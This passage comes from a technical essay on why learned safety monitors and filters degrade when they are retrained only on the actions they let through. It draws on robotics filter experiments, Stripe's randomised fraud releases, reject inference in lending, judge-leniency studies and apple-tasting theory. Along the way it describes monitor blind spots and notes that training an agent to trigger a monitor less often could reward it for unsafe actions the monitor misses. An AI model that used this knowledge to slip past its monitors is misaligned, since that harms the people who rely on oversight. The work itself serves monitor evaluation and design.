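Liley and colleagues discuss, as one remedy, a hold-out set of patients who are given no score, so that their outcomes show the untreated risk. For a monitor, this would mean letting some actions run unscreened. An easier safeguard is to keep labelled examples from before the monitor existed, along with harms found by other means, and include them in every retraining. These examples have to come from outside the filter, since the simulated lender gained almost nothing from its own older records. They also go out of date, because an archive can hold only the kinds of action that earlier agents proposed.

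## Experiments with learned safety filters in simulated and physical systems

Most of the evidence on retraining so far comes from simulated lenders and worked examples. Robotics is a closer parallel because engineers routinely put a filter between a learning controller and the machine it drives. They can also run an unsafe action in a simulator to see what the filter prevented.

The agents in these experiments learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a numerical reward after each one and gradually favour the actions that earn more. A safety filter checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors. The filter usually replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, often the closest it can find, so the task continues, whereas the monitor in the running example stops the task.

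### The proposed action or the executed one

After each step, the learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the filter intervened, the learner could store either the action it proposed or the action that ran. Suppose a drone near a wall proposes a thrust of 10 towards it, the filter reduces the thrust to 2, and the drone earns a reward of 5. If the learner stores the thrust as 10, it credits the reward to an action that never ran. Storing 2 instead makes the record physically accurate but leaves it with no feedback about proposing 10.

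According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), whether to store the proposed action or the executed one depends partly on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms learn only from the current controller's own choices, so they have to store the proposed action. Others can learn from actions from any source, so they can store the executed action and treat the filter as an expert demonstrator.

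Storing proposals makes the filter part of the world that the agent learns about. The estimated values are then correct for that world, since proposing a thrust of 10 does earn 5 while the filter is on. But many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action, a problem that Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. These proposals all earn the same reward, however unsafe they are, so the critic, the part of the learner that estimates the future reward from each action, has no basis for distinguishing them.

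*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) reports that a safety filter prevented learning altogether in four of ten training runs. The simulated task was to balance a pole on a moving cart while staying within position and angle limits. The four stalled runs earned total rewards of 8 to 32, while the rest earned about 136. In one stalled run, the filter turned 55% of the possible actions into a single action, and the critic gave every action almost the same value, with a spread below 0.001, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. The remedy was to penalize a proposed action more heavily the more the filter had to correct it. All four stalled runs then recovered.

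Storing executed actions causes a different problem. The critic learns only about actions that the filter allowed, but the controller still searches over every action it could propose, so it relies on estimates for actions the critic was not trained on. When Kushwaha and Biron trained the critic this way, one run in ten stalled even with the penalty. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) warns that critics can overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter corrected. It avoids the search by training the controller to imitate the executed safe actions, with more weight on those that turned out well.

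Training a monitor on a dangerous proposed action paired with the harmless result of its replacement has the same effect as labeling blocked actions harmless. A coding agent's log can contain this error if the monitor blocks a forced overwrite of a repository, the agent does an ordinary update instead, and the log marks the whole episode as a success. Storing both actions and recording which one ran avoids the false label.

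### Agents that depend on the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested what happens when an agent trains with a filter and the filter is then removed. A simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight that went slightly beyond its position limits. The maximum total reward was 250. The filter used a model of the drone's physics to look ahead and correct any thrust that would lead to a violation. The drones that trained with the filter also started each flight from a safe state and received a penalty for corrections. The others trained without a filter, in some cases with a penalty for breaking the limits. The researchers trained each version five times.

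| Training | Average reward with the filter on | Average reward with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

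The differences in the middle column are small compared with the spread between flights of about 14 points or more. The clear benefit of the filter came during training, when the filtered drones broke a limit on about 0.2% of steps and the unfiltered ones on 67% to 83%. On a real drone, five flights with a filter-trained controller averaged 316.1 out of 375. A controller trained with only a penalty for violations averaged nearly as much, 311.7, and one trained with neither averaged 263.5.

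The last column shows how misleading a record collected with the filter on can be. At a penalty of 1, the drone had the best score of all with the filter but could barely fly the course without it. A heavier penalty removed most of its dependence on the filter, although every version still broke the limits without it. Kushwaha and Biron got better results with their own simulated drones. With their correction penalty, at most 2.1% of episodes were unsafe on average in any task with the filter off.

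In the drone experiments, the filter calculates its correction from physics and explicit limits, so a smaller correction usually means a safer proposal. If developers of language-model agents copied the penalty to train an agent to trigger a learned monitor less often, they would also reward the agent for unsafe actions that the monitor misses.

### What goes missing from the filter's own data

Suppose a filter always brakes a robot one metre before a wall. Its log contains no cases of later braking, so nobody can tell from it whether half a metre would have been enough. As the agent controlling the robot learns to work within the filter, it also stops proposing some of the actions the filter used to correct. The log ends up covering the middle of the room in detail but contains few of the near-failures that would show where the filter's boundary should be.

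A person can label the missing cases by judging each proposal. In William Saunders and co-authors' 2017 study of human intervention, a learned blocker replaced the person who had been overriding the agent. The person's decisions cover blocked proposals as well as passed ones, so training on them avoids the selective-labels problem. The labels may still cover too few situations, because the agent keeps learning after the person leaves and may propose actions the person never judged.

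Kushwaha and Biron measured how much a narrow range of data can weaken a safety filter. Their filter predicts the machine's next state with a learned model, then adds a safety margin meant to cover 95% of the model's errors. They first collected data by flying one trained controller with a little random noise. On new flights by that controller, the margin covered 94% to 96% of errors. On controllers produced by later training, it typically covered 31% in one drone task, and the lowest coverage on any drone was 3%.

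This happened because the first controller nearly always did the same thing in the same situation. Only about 3% of the variation in its actions was independent of the drone's state, so the model couldn't separate the effect of an action from the effect of the situation that prompted it. Its estimates of how strongly the four motors lift the drone were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, and the last error reversed the estimated direction of that motor's push. These errors didn't show up on the original controller's flights. The data came close to violating positivity, because in each state most actions had almost no chance of appearing.

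Of the two obvious repairs, only adding much more noise during data collection worked well. Recomputing the margin on a later controller's flights restored its coverage but made it 5 to 13 times wider, and in the altitude constraints the motors no longer had enough power to enforce it comfortably. The added noise corrected the model itself. On the three-dimensional drone, coverage for the controllers least like the original rose from 17–52% to 83–98%. This supports the argument for randomised release, since a moderate amount of randomness in the actions corrected the model and recalibration couldn't. The extra noise also made runs go out of control slightly more often, but crashes did no damage because the drone was simulated.

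Extra noise wasn't enough to keep two simulated legged robots within a speed limit. With a margin fixed before training, the robots broke the limit on 31.9% and 72.3% of steps. When Kushwaha and Biron adjusted the margin after every step according to the latest prediction error, these rates fell to 2.4% and 0.0%. This method depends on the filter correcting actions instead of stopping the task, so that some action always runs and every step provides a new error to measure. When a monitor blocks a command instead, there is no new error to use for the adjustment.

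An inaccurate filter doesn't always lead to accidents. After improving the data, Kushwaha and Biron replaced the learned model in the cart and drone filters with the simulator's own physics, whose errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The results hardly changed, apart from one test with a lighter drone. The drones were close to a limit on at most 3% of steps, so errors rarely mattered. The legged robots were close to a limit on 69% and 99% of steps. Like the drones, a coding agent doing routine edits may rarely come close to a limit, so its monitor could be inaccurate for months without an accident.

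### Replay from a backup controller

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a filter for high-dimensional robots, most directly tests whether learning from filtered runs makes a filter worse. Zhang and colleagues train one network to estimate the worst harm that will follow from each action, and a second to correct actions based on that estimate. Both learn from a large store of past experience, which keeps old unsafe and near-boundary moments for later training. Zhang and colleagues also let a backup controller, trained only to reduce harm, take over some of the runs, and they use these runs to train the filter but not the agent.

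They then replaced the backup controller's runs with more runs by the filtered agent. In the simpler of two tasks, a point moves along a line and must stay within bounds, although the reward is higher outside them. The share of safe runs in this task fell from 100% to 83.9%. In the other task, which uses a simulated car, it fell from 100% to 97.7%.

These are averages over three training runs each, and the first has a standard deviation of 27.9 points. Results of 100%, 100% and 52% would give almost exactly that spread, so the filtered data were apparently good enough in two runs and failed badly in the third. The average reward barely changed, from −220.6 to −221.6, so a team watching the agent's performance would have had no warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the harm estimates were unreliable in situations missing from the data. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

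Adding more dangerous proposals didn't have the same benefit. In another variant, the agent trained without the filter in its loop, so it proposed more unsafe actions for the filter to correct. Safety fell to 97.5% and 98.4% in the two tasks, possibly because those proposals took up too much of the stored data. The backup runs probably helped because they showed how to recover from dangerous situations. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be sandboxed sessions that start just after a mistake and record which recoveries work.

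Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, get the missing failures from a learned simulator. Each round has these steps:

1. Several models learn to predict the machine's behaviour from all the real data so far. Where they disagree, the prediction counts as uncertain.
2. A new filter trains entirely inside these models and learns to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. It practises more often from states in earlier failed runs.
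3. The agent trains with this filter and collects new real data, which makes the models reliable over a larger area.

The filter avoids a region partly because the models' predictions there are uncertain. Data from just inside the boundary can reduce that uncertainty, so the next filter can be less strict. In the lending simulations, by contrast, a rejection was treated as a settled prediction, and a group that the lender rejected never came back.

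On a cart-and-pole task and a simulated walking robot, this method had at least 100 times fewer failures than three alternatives, over ten runs each. No run on the cart had more than one failure. When Eisele and colleagues removed the extra practice from failed runs, failures increased. The count excludes failures during the collection of the initial data, which the method needs before it can start. The known region grew less for the walking robot, whose performance stagnated. Eisele and colleagues say the method is limited in how efficiently it can expand this region in high-dimensional problems. An agent with a command line has a far larger space to explore than a robot with six joints.

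### Filters that refuse too much

Two filters with the same miss rate can differ greatly in how many safe actions they refuse. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared three filters for a ball rolling through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. A planner steers the ball using a compressed representation of the camera image. The first filter reads the planner's representation. The second reads a representation that was also trained on safety labels. The third has its own encoder, trained only to predict safety. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it should miss about 2% of hazards.

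| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | All hazards missed | Hazards due to the block missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's representation | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels in training | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but many of the remaining runs ended in a collision. The first filter did badly because the planner's representation leaves out the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The first filter couldn't distinguish the two scenes in any pair, while the third classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

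The paper also proves a lower limit on how many safe actions a filter must refuse to catch every recorded hazard. If the filter gives one verdict for each group of similar representations and actions, it must refuse every group that contains a hazard, including the safe actions in that group. With the planner's representation, 96% to 97% of safe actions were in such groups, compared with 44% to 46% with the separate encoder. A trained classifier can do better because it can separate cases within a group, but it can't recover information that the representation has dropped.

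A monitor that misses 2% of harmful actions overall can still miss 15% of one type. Retraining on the actions it passed wouldn't fix this if the monitor never receives the relevant information, such as who owns a cluster job.

The 2% target depends on unfiltered data. Mootz and colleagues set the thresholds using hazards from simulated episodes of random actions, in which nothing prevented collisions. A log of passed actions would contain only the hazards that an earlier filter had missed. Even with this unfiltered data, the guarantee covers only random actions. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to the planner's own proposals for future work.

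### When filtered training costs the agent nothing

It would be wrong to conclude that filtering always damages learning. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that with the right filter, an agent loses no final performance. Consider the largest set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the machine in that set. A filter φ is perfect if, in every state s of the set,

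φ(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

The first condition makes the filter sufficient, and the second makes it least restrictive. Let V\*(s) be the highest average long-run reward that any always-safe controller can earn from state s, and let V\*φ(s) be the highest that an agent can earn when all its proposals go through the filter. Then

V\*φ(s) = V\*(s)

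The filter never alters a safe action, so any safe controller can run inside it unchanged, and V\*φ can't be lower than V\*. V\*φ can't be higher either, because the actions that run form a safe controller whatever the agent proposes. Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary problems still converges in the filtered problem, and that the agent never fails during training.

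One study tested two safety filters on a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. Both filters used neural networks trained to estimate which states were safe. The first relied on these estimates directly and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. The second simulated each proposed action, followed by an emergency stop, and allowed the action only if the car came to rest safely. It had no violations in five training runs per task. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the alternatives.

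The theorem assumes a fixed filter, so it doesn't extend to one that is still learning. An agent can converge only if the same proposal keeps having the same effect, and retraining the filter changes those effects. Developers can reduce this problem by alternating between training the filter and training the agent. Zhang and colleagues hold the filter fixed during each update of the agent, while Eisele and colleagues retrain both from scratch in every round. When Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a new agent with it, at least 99.98% of runs were safe and the reward was close to the original. But they state that the equivalence between filtered and safe performance isn't guaranteed for their learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one.

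A filter that learns from its own log is also unlikely to be least restrictive. If it wrongly blocks a safe shortcut, the agent will settle on the best remaining route, and further training of the agent can't reveal how much better the shortcut would have been.

The theorem also does not cover training the next filter. Under a perfect filter, no run ends in failure, so the log contains no examples of harm. The agent can learn everything it needs from such a log, but a new filter trained on it alone could not learn what to stop. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by building the filter first, in a simulator where failures are allowed, and then keeping it fixed.

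An engineer who wants to change the agent or the filter can test the new combination directly. Kushwaha and Biron fix a list of safety margins in advance and try them in order, each on fresh simulated runs with the filter on. A margin passes if at most 8 of 300 runs are unsafe, which supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true risk is no more than 5%. The test doesn't depend on assumptions about the filter's model, but it covers only one fixed agent and one fixed filter. It also needs many more runs when the harm is rare. Showing a risk of at most one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs, all of them safe.

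### Reconstructing what a driver prevented

Waymo's published reconstructions, described earlier, simulated what the car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. Propensity weighting can't replace these simulations, because drivers don't take over at random with known probabilities and the weights grow too quickly over many steps.

The simulator has to be extremely accurate for the total to mean much. Waymo's 29 simulated contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of takeovers, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers. Even a simulator that is right about 99.9% of takeovers could wrongly produce a contact in the other 0.1%, which would add at least 29 false contacts and double the count. Errors in the other direction could hide most of the real contacts.

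A simulation will undercount collisions if its simulated people brake too quickly and overcount them if they brake too slowly. The model of their behaviour has to be accurate in the last second or two before a crash, but test drives rarely record those moments because takeovers prevent them. The drone with one motor reversed shows that a model can predict the usual actions well and still be very wrong about actions missing from its data.

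Engineers could partly check the simulator by starting it a few seconds before each of the 18 real contacts and seeing whether it predicts them. But the safety driver didn't prevent these contacts, perhaps because they came without warning or seemed too minor to avoid, so they may not resemble the cases in which the driver saw danger coming.

It is safer to trust the simulator only where several plausible versions of it give the same result, as Eisele and colleagues do with their learned models. When the versions give different results for a takeover, the engineers can treat its outcome as unknown and report a range for the number of contacts, as with the worst-case bounds for blocked actions.

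## Evidence from letting some blocked cases through

A simulator can supply missing outcomes without risk, but those outcomes depend on its model of the world. Some organisations have real outcomes for cases their filter would normally stop. A few let such cases through on purpose. In others, different people decided different cases, and the lenient ones released some that the strict ones would have refused.

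### Stripe's released charges

Stripe, the payments company whose new models risked losing their ability to detect fraud, adds a little randomness to its live decisions. Michael Manapat explained why in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* (2015), and his 2018 talk of the same name gives the details.

In the 2018 talk, Stripe trains a fraud model on payments from 2013, tests it on that October's payments and starts blocking every charge that scores above 50 out of 100. The test data stop in October because cardholders can take two months to dispute a charge. A year later the team repeats the exercise on 2014's payments with the same features and algorithm, and the new model does much worse, both in testing and in use. The first model had been blocking charges all year, so the second could learn only from the charges the first had let through. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat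 rejects that as the reason for so large a drop.

Stripe's first remedy was to release a random 5% of the charges it would have blocked. Suppose it blocks charges that score above 50. Of a million charges, 900,000 score below 50, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. Stripe releases 5,000 of the 100,000 that score above 50, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released charge represents 20 that scored above 50, so the model must have caught about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds. Its recall is about 89% and its precision about 80%. In retraining, each released charge counts 20 times and each charge that scored below 50 counts once.

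With 4,000 released frauds, the sampling error in the recall estimate is only about 0.2 percentage points either way, but Stripe could have stopped those frauds.

A uniform release rate also spends much of that money on charges that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore made the chance of release fall as the score rises. It might release many charges with a score of 51, fewer at 80 and perhaps one in 10,000 at 100. Manapat compares this to a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud a month and wants to spend it where the model is least certain. For each charge, Stripe records the score, the chance of release, the original decision and the final one.

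| Score | Chance of running | What happened | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 30% | Stayed blocked | None |
| 60 | 25% | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Fraud | 5 |

Each payment's weight is one divided by its chance of running, as in the earlier formula for logged decisions. To judge the rule "block above 50", Stripe adds up the weights of the payments that scored above 50, which come to 9. Fraud accounts for 5 of that 9, so precision is 5/9, or 56%. The two frauds in the table have a total weight of 6, and the rule catches 5 of that 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%.

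The same rows can test other rules. Blocking above 40 gives a precision of 60% and catches all the fraud. Blocking above 62 gives a precision of 100% and catches 5/6 of the fraud. An ordinary trial would have to run each rule on live payments, but one set of released charges can test any number of rules or new models. These figures are invented to illustrate the method and don't measure Stripe's accuracy. With millions of real rows, Stripe can estimate the uncertainty by resampling the rows a thousand times and repeating the calculation.

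Manapat reports two practical problems. Stripe's first estimates of precision and recall over the previous 90 days were unstable. A charge released with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates changed sharply whenever such a charge entered or left the window. The second problem is that charges aren't independent, because a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. Stripe therefore makes one random decision for the whole checkout session.

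Releasing blocked actions mostly near the threshold, as Stripe does, helps a team decide whether to move its threshold slightly, but it gives a less precise estimate of how much harm the monitor stops in total. In the running example, 66 of the monitor's blocked harmful actions score between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other 84 score between 0.6 and 0.8. If the team releases 20% of the lower group and 2% of the upper one, about 15 harmful actions run, as they would if it released 10% of everything. Compared with that flat rate, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 24 to 16 for the lower group but rises from 37 to 66 for the total, almost entirely because of the upper group. A team that wants to estimate the total would do better with a flatter rate, if it can tolerate the releases.

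### Loans approved at random

Lenders have tried for decades to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Most studies have tested these guesses on applicants the lender accepted, which can't show whether the guesses about refused applicants were right. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, ran a better test using 1,967 applications that Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved at random. According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), an earlier study of the same data, these customers got their loans without any scoring.

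About 66% of the random loans defaulted, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the usual way. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so these rates imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. The filter reduced defaults, but it also refused many people who would have repaid.

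Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with several kinds of reject inference and tested them all on the random loans. AUC is again the chance that a model ranks a good case above a bad one. The last column assumes the lender accepts the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
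| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by the model's own cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Heckman's correction, in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Give more weight to accepted people who resemble them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label them at random, using an assumed default rate for each score range | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad produced the worst model in the study. This is the lending equivalent of treating every blocked action as a confirmed harm. Most of the other methods made little difference.

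The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues developed, labels only some of the refused applicants. It first discards those least like accepted applicants, because their labels would be unreliable, and those most like them, because they would add little. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants it is most confident about, marking more as bad risks than good ones. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until performance stops improving. In simulations, this recovered about a quarter of the loss that filtering caused. Labelling every refused applicant gave worse models, because the errors in the labels outweighed the benefit of complete data.

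For a monitor, the discarded cases may be the important ones, because a blocked command unlike any the monitor has let through might be a new kind of attack.

Reject inference helped much more with testing a model than with training one. Kozodoi and colleagues kept the refused applicants in the test set and drew their outcomes at random, using default probabilities from an earlier model, then repeated the draws and averaged the results. Measured against the random loans, the typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123, when they tested on accepted applicants alone, to 0.011. Propensity weighting did no better overall than ignoring refused applicants. A version of the doubly robust estimator adapted for credit scoring did worse on both measures it could estimate. In a simulated business case with loans averaging $375, better training added about $3 of profit per loan and better testing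 added about $29.

The same calculation is easy for a monitor. The 300 blocked actions score 0.6 on average, so taking the scores as probabilities gives 180 harmful actions and a recall of 78%, close to the true 75%. But if someone had recalibrated the scores with the flat curve described earlier, each blocked action would be given a 20% chance of harm, and the estimated recall would be 55%. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, even badly distorted scores gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants. However, Monedo had to make 1,967 loans without its old scores to learn that they were good enough, and about 1,300 of those loans went bad.

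### Judges who differ in leniency

Releasing blocked cases on purpose is sometimes unnecessary because decision-makers already disagree about which cases to release. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that compares a predictive model with human judges using the outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges released.

Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. The most lenient judge releases 90 out of 100, and 18 of them fail to return. A stricter judge releases 80 out of 100, and 14 fail to return. To test a model at the stricter judge's release rate, an analyst takes the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 10 with the highest risk predicted by the model. If 8 of those 10 had failed to return, 10 failures remain among the other 80, compared with 14 among the 80 the stricter judge released.

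All of these outcomes actually happened, so the analyst doesn't have to predict what a detained defendant would have done. The comparison is valid even if the judges noticed things in court that aren't in the records, because random assignment gives both judges similar defendants.

Contraction still needs strong conditions. The model's release rate can't exceed the lenient judge's, because nobody has outcomes for the 10 defendants whom that judge detained. The calculation assumes that the model would detain those 10 too. If it would release some of them, it would have to detain others instead, and its true failure rate could be higher or lower. The result will also be noisy if the most lenient judge heard few cases. A related assumption in studies of bail is that judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release, but this is often false in practice.

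*The Selective Labels Problem* tested contraction on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors used it on bail records and found that algorithms could outperform some judges. The same paper calls the method heuristic. D'Amour describes recent work by Ben-Michael and co-authors, who improved on such heuristics with more rigorous estimates and tried their approach in a criminal-justice setting.

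A company could create its own lenient judge by randomly assigning sessions to monitors with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. For every 10,000 actions, the looser monitor would block 150 and let 116 harmful ones through. Suppose a candidate monitor would block the same 150 plus the 150 it ranks next, and 80 of the added 150 turn out to be harmful. It would then miss 36 harmful actions, compared with 50 for the current monitor. The looser monitor would let 66 more harmful actions run per 10,000 than the current one does, and the company would still learn nothing about actions that score above 0.6, because both monitors block them.

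Customers already create such differences by choosing different settings. But people who loosen a monitor's rules probably use their agents for different work, so their sessions aren't comparable in the way that randomly assigned defendants are.

### Apple tasting

In 2000 David Helmbold, Nick Littlestone and Philip Long published "apple tasting", a simple mathematical model of how much to release. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts whether each one is good. It tastes the apples it predicts are good and finds out whether they are. It throws the rest away and learns nothing about them. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes. For a monitor, tasting means letting an action run.

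*Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a problem as learnable if the learner's expected number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A learner that never tastes apples it expects to be bad can fail this test, because it may discard the same kind of good apple forever.

A rough calculation shows how much tasting is enough. Suppose some rule in the learner's repertoire is always right, and an ordinary learner that saw every answer would make at most M mistakes before finding it. Now let the learner taste each apple that it expects to be bad with probability p. It discards about 1/p good apples, on average, for every such mistake that it discovers, so it discards at most about M/p in total. Over T rounds it also tastes at most about pT apples that it expected to be bad. The total is

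pT + M/p

which is smallest when p = √(M/T). The learner then makes at most about 2√(MT) mistakes.

If M is 4 and T is 10,000 rounds, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it expects to be bad, and it will make at most about 400 mistakes. Over a million rounds, it should taste 0.2% of them and will make at most about 4,000 mistakes. The maximum mistake rate falls from 4% to 0.4%, but the maximum number of mistakes rises tenfold. Under the theory, this counts as successful learning, but a safety team would have to deal with the harm from each additional mistake.

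The theory also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a harmful release is C times as bad as a false alarm, the best release rate falls to √(M/(CT)), so a team can learn less this way as the harm gets more serious. With 10,000 rounds and C at 100, the rate is 0.2%, which allows up to about 20 harmful releases and 2,000 false alarms. With C at 10,000, the rate is 0.02%, or about two harmful releases at most. But the limit on false alarms is then 20,000, more than the number of rounds, so the calculation no longer guarantees that the monitor learns anything.

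The rule for releasing blocked cases can be fixed rather than random. Most earlier algorithms used randomness, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a fixed rule can also learn anything that is learnable when every answer is visible. However, a team using a fixed rule would lose the known release probabilities it needs for weighting. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that sees the whole batch and chooses the order of the cases, much like a team working through a backlog of blocked actions.

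### Why a strict threshold stays strict

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that a lender can keep an overly strict rule indefinitely if it never accepts anyone it expects to default. Its training data cover only the applicants it accepted. If they all repay, a learning algorithm that changes the rule only when the rule makes a mistake on those data will leave it unchanged, so the lender will keep refusing everyone it would have refused at the start.

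The proof allows for learning algorithms that sometimes loosen the rule anyway. If the chance of that in round t is at most δₜ, the chance that the lender still hasn't found the best rule by round T is at least

1 − (δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δₜ), summed up to t = T

The best rule may itself be a hard threshold, and the lender still can't reach it by moving from one hard threshold to another.

A lending example with credit scores from 300 to 820 illustrates a milder form of the problem. A new lender makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. It first lends only to applicants above a cut-off score, then fits a logistic model to the results and lends to anyone with a predicted repayment rate above 70%. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless even with 10,000 applicants, so the problem wasn't a lack of data. A looser first cut-off could lead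 to nearly optimal decisions.

Kilbertus and colleagues' remedy is an "exploring policy", which gives every kind of case some chance of acceptance. They prove that such policies can get lenders as close as they like to the best possible result. One way is to accept everyone the best rule would accept, and everyone else with probability 1/n, where n keeps growing. Accepting every nth case instead of choosing at random would also work. They note that releasing every defendant on a coin flip would be unethical, and that even milder randomness raises harder questions in criminal justice than in lending. Their practical version always accepts applicants predicted to repay and randomises only among the rest, much like Stripe's curve.

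### When the answer is worth the risk

According to slides from IBM Research (2021), this approach doesn't account for the losses from exploration. The slides present Wei's *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), which adds up the gains and losses from every decision, including those made while learning. The reward is 1 − c for a success, −c for a failure and 0 for a refusal. Rewards count for less the further in the future they are.

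If all cases look alike, Wei proves that the best policy is a threshold on the estimated chance of success, and that this threshold becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early outcomes can improve many later decisions, so the policy should accept some cases where it expects a loss. Later outcomes add less, so there is less reason to accept such cases. When cases fall into a limited number of types, the best policy uses a separate threshold for each type. For more varied cases, the paper uses a classifier and resamples its training data to measure the classifier's uncertainty.

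A simplified example shows how much future decisions can matter. Suppose a type of command is either always harmless or always harmful, so a single release reveals which it is. Suppose also that c is 0.9, meaning a harmful release does nine times as much harm as a harmless one does good, and that future decisions, after discounting, count as much as 100 present ones. A release is then worthwhile only if the command has at least a 90% chance of being harmless when we consider the current decision alone, but a chance of about 8% is enough when we include the later benefits.

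If the harm is 9,999 times as large as the benefit, a command should be released only if it has at least a 99% chance of being harmless, even counting all the later benefits. Few commands that a reasonable monitor blocks would meet that threshold, so for severe harms the best policy is to release almost none of them.

Sometimes a team can find out the truth without releasing anything. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) describes a hospital that can either test a patient for a disease or predict the result, and learns the truth only if it tests. The hospital must test as few people as possible while keeping its overall share of wrong answers below α at every point, with probability at least 1 − δ.

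Baharav and colleagues' algorithm estimates each patient's risk and tests everyone whose prediction is too uncertain. It starts with a wide band of uncertainty and narrows it as test results arrive. They prove that it meets the error limit and that, over T patients, it uses only about √T more tests than a hospital that knew the risks perfectly, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Simulations with artificial data were consistent with these results, and the researchers are now working on malaria screening.

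For a monitor, a test would be a careful human review or a trial in a sandbox. The result supports using these tests on uncertain actions, but its guarantee protects only weakly against rare harm. In the running example, a rule that allowed every action would be wrong only 2% of the time. Even a 0.5% limit on errors would allow 50 errors in 10,000 actions, and all 50 could be missed harms, as many as the current monitor misses.

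The theorem also assumes that the distribution of cases stays the same, but a new version of the agent would change it. In the version of the theorem that Baharav and colleagues analyse, the scale of the risk model keeps every patient's risk between about 27% and 73%. A hospital with a 5% error limit would therefore have to test more than 80% of patients, even if it knew every patient's risk exactly. Most of an agent's actions carry far less than a 27% risk, so a monitor would need a result that covers much lower risks.

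### When one release is too many

The main objection to deliberately releasing any blocked action is that a single one might do unacceptable harm. Stripe can set a budget for releasing blocked charges because a fraudulent charge can't cost more than the amount charged, but the harm from a command run on a company's servers has no such limit.

The loss may fall on people who didn't choose to take the risk. In card fraud, the merchant loses the money when a cardholder disputes a charge, unless Stripe covers the loss. A randomly approved borrower who can't repay is left with a debt. If a company lets a blocked command run to measure its monitor, the command could harm customers who have records on the server and don't know about the experiment.

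One reply is to release only actions that score just above the threshold. But the score estimates how likely harm is, not how severe it would be, and deleting a production database could easily score 0.45. The approach also leaves the higher scores unmeasured. Suppose the team learns exactly how many actions scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 are harmful, but nothing about the 150 that score higher. Its monitor's recall could be anywhere from 57% to 81%. If the team also assumes that higher-scoring actions are at least as likely to be harmful, the range narrows to between 73% and 81%. That is much narrower than the original 0% to 86%, but the lower limit depends on an assumption that nobody has tested for scores above 0.6.

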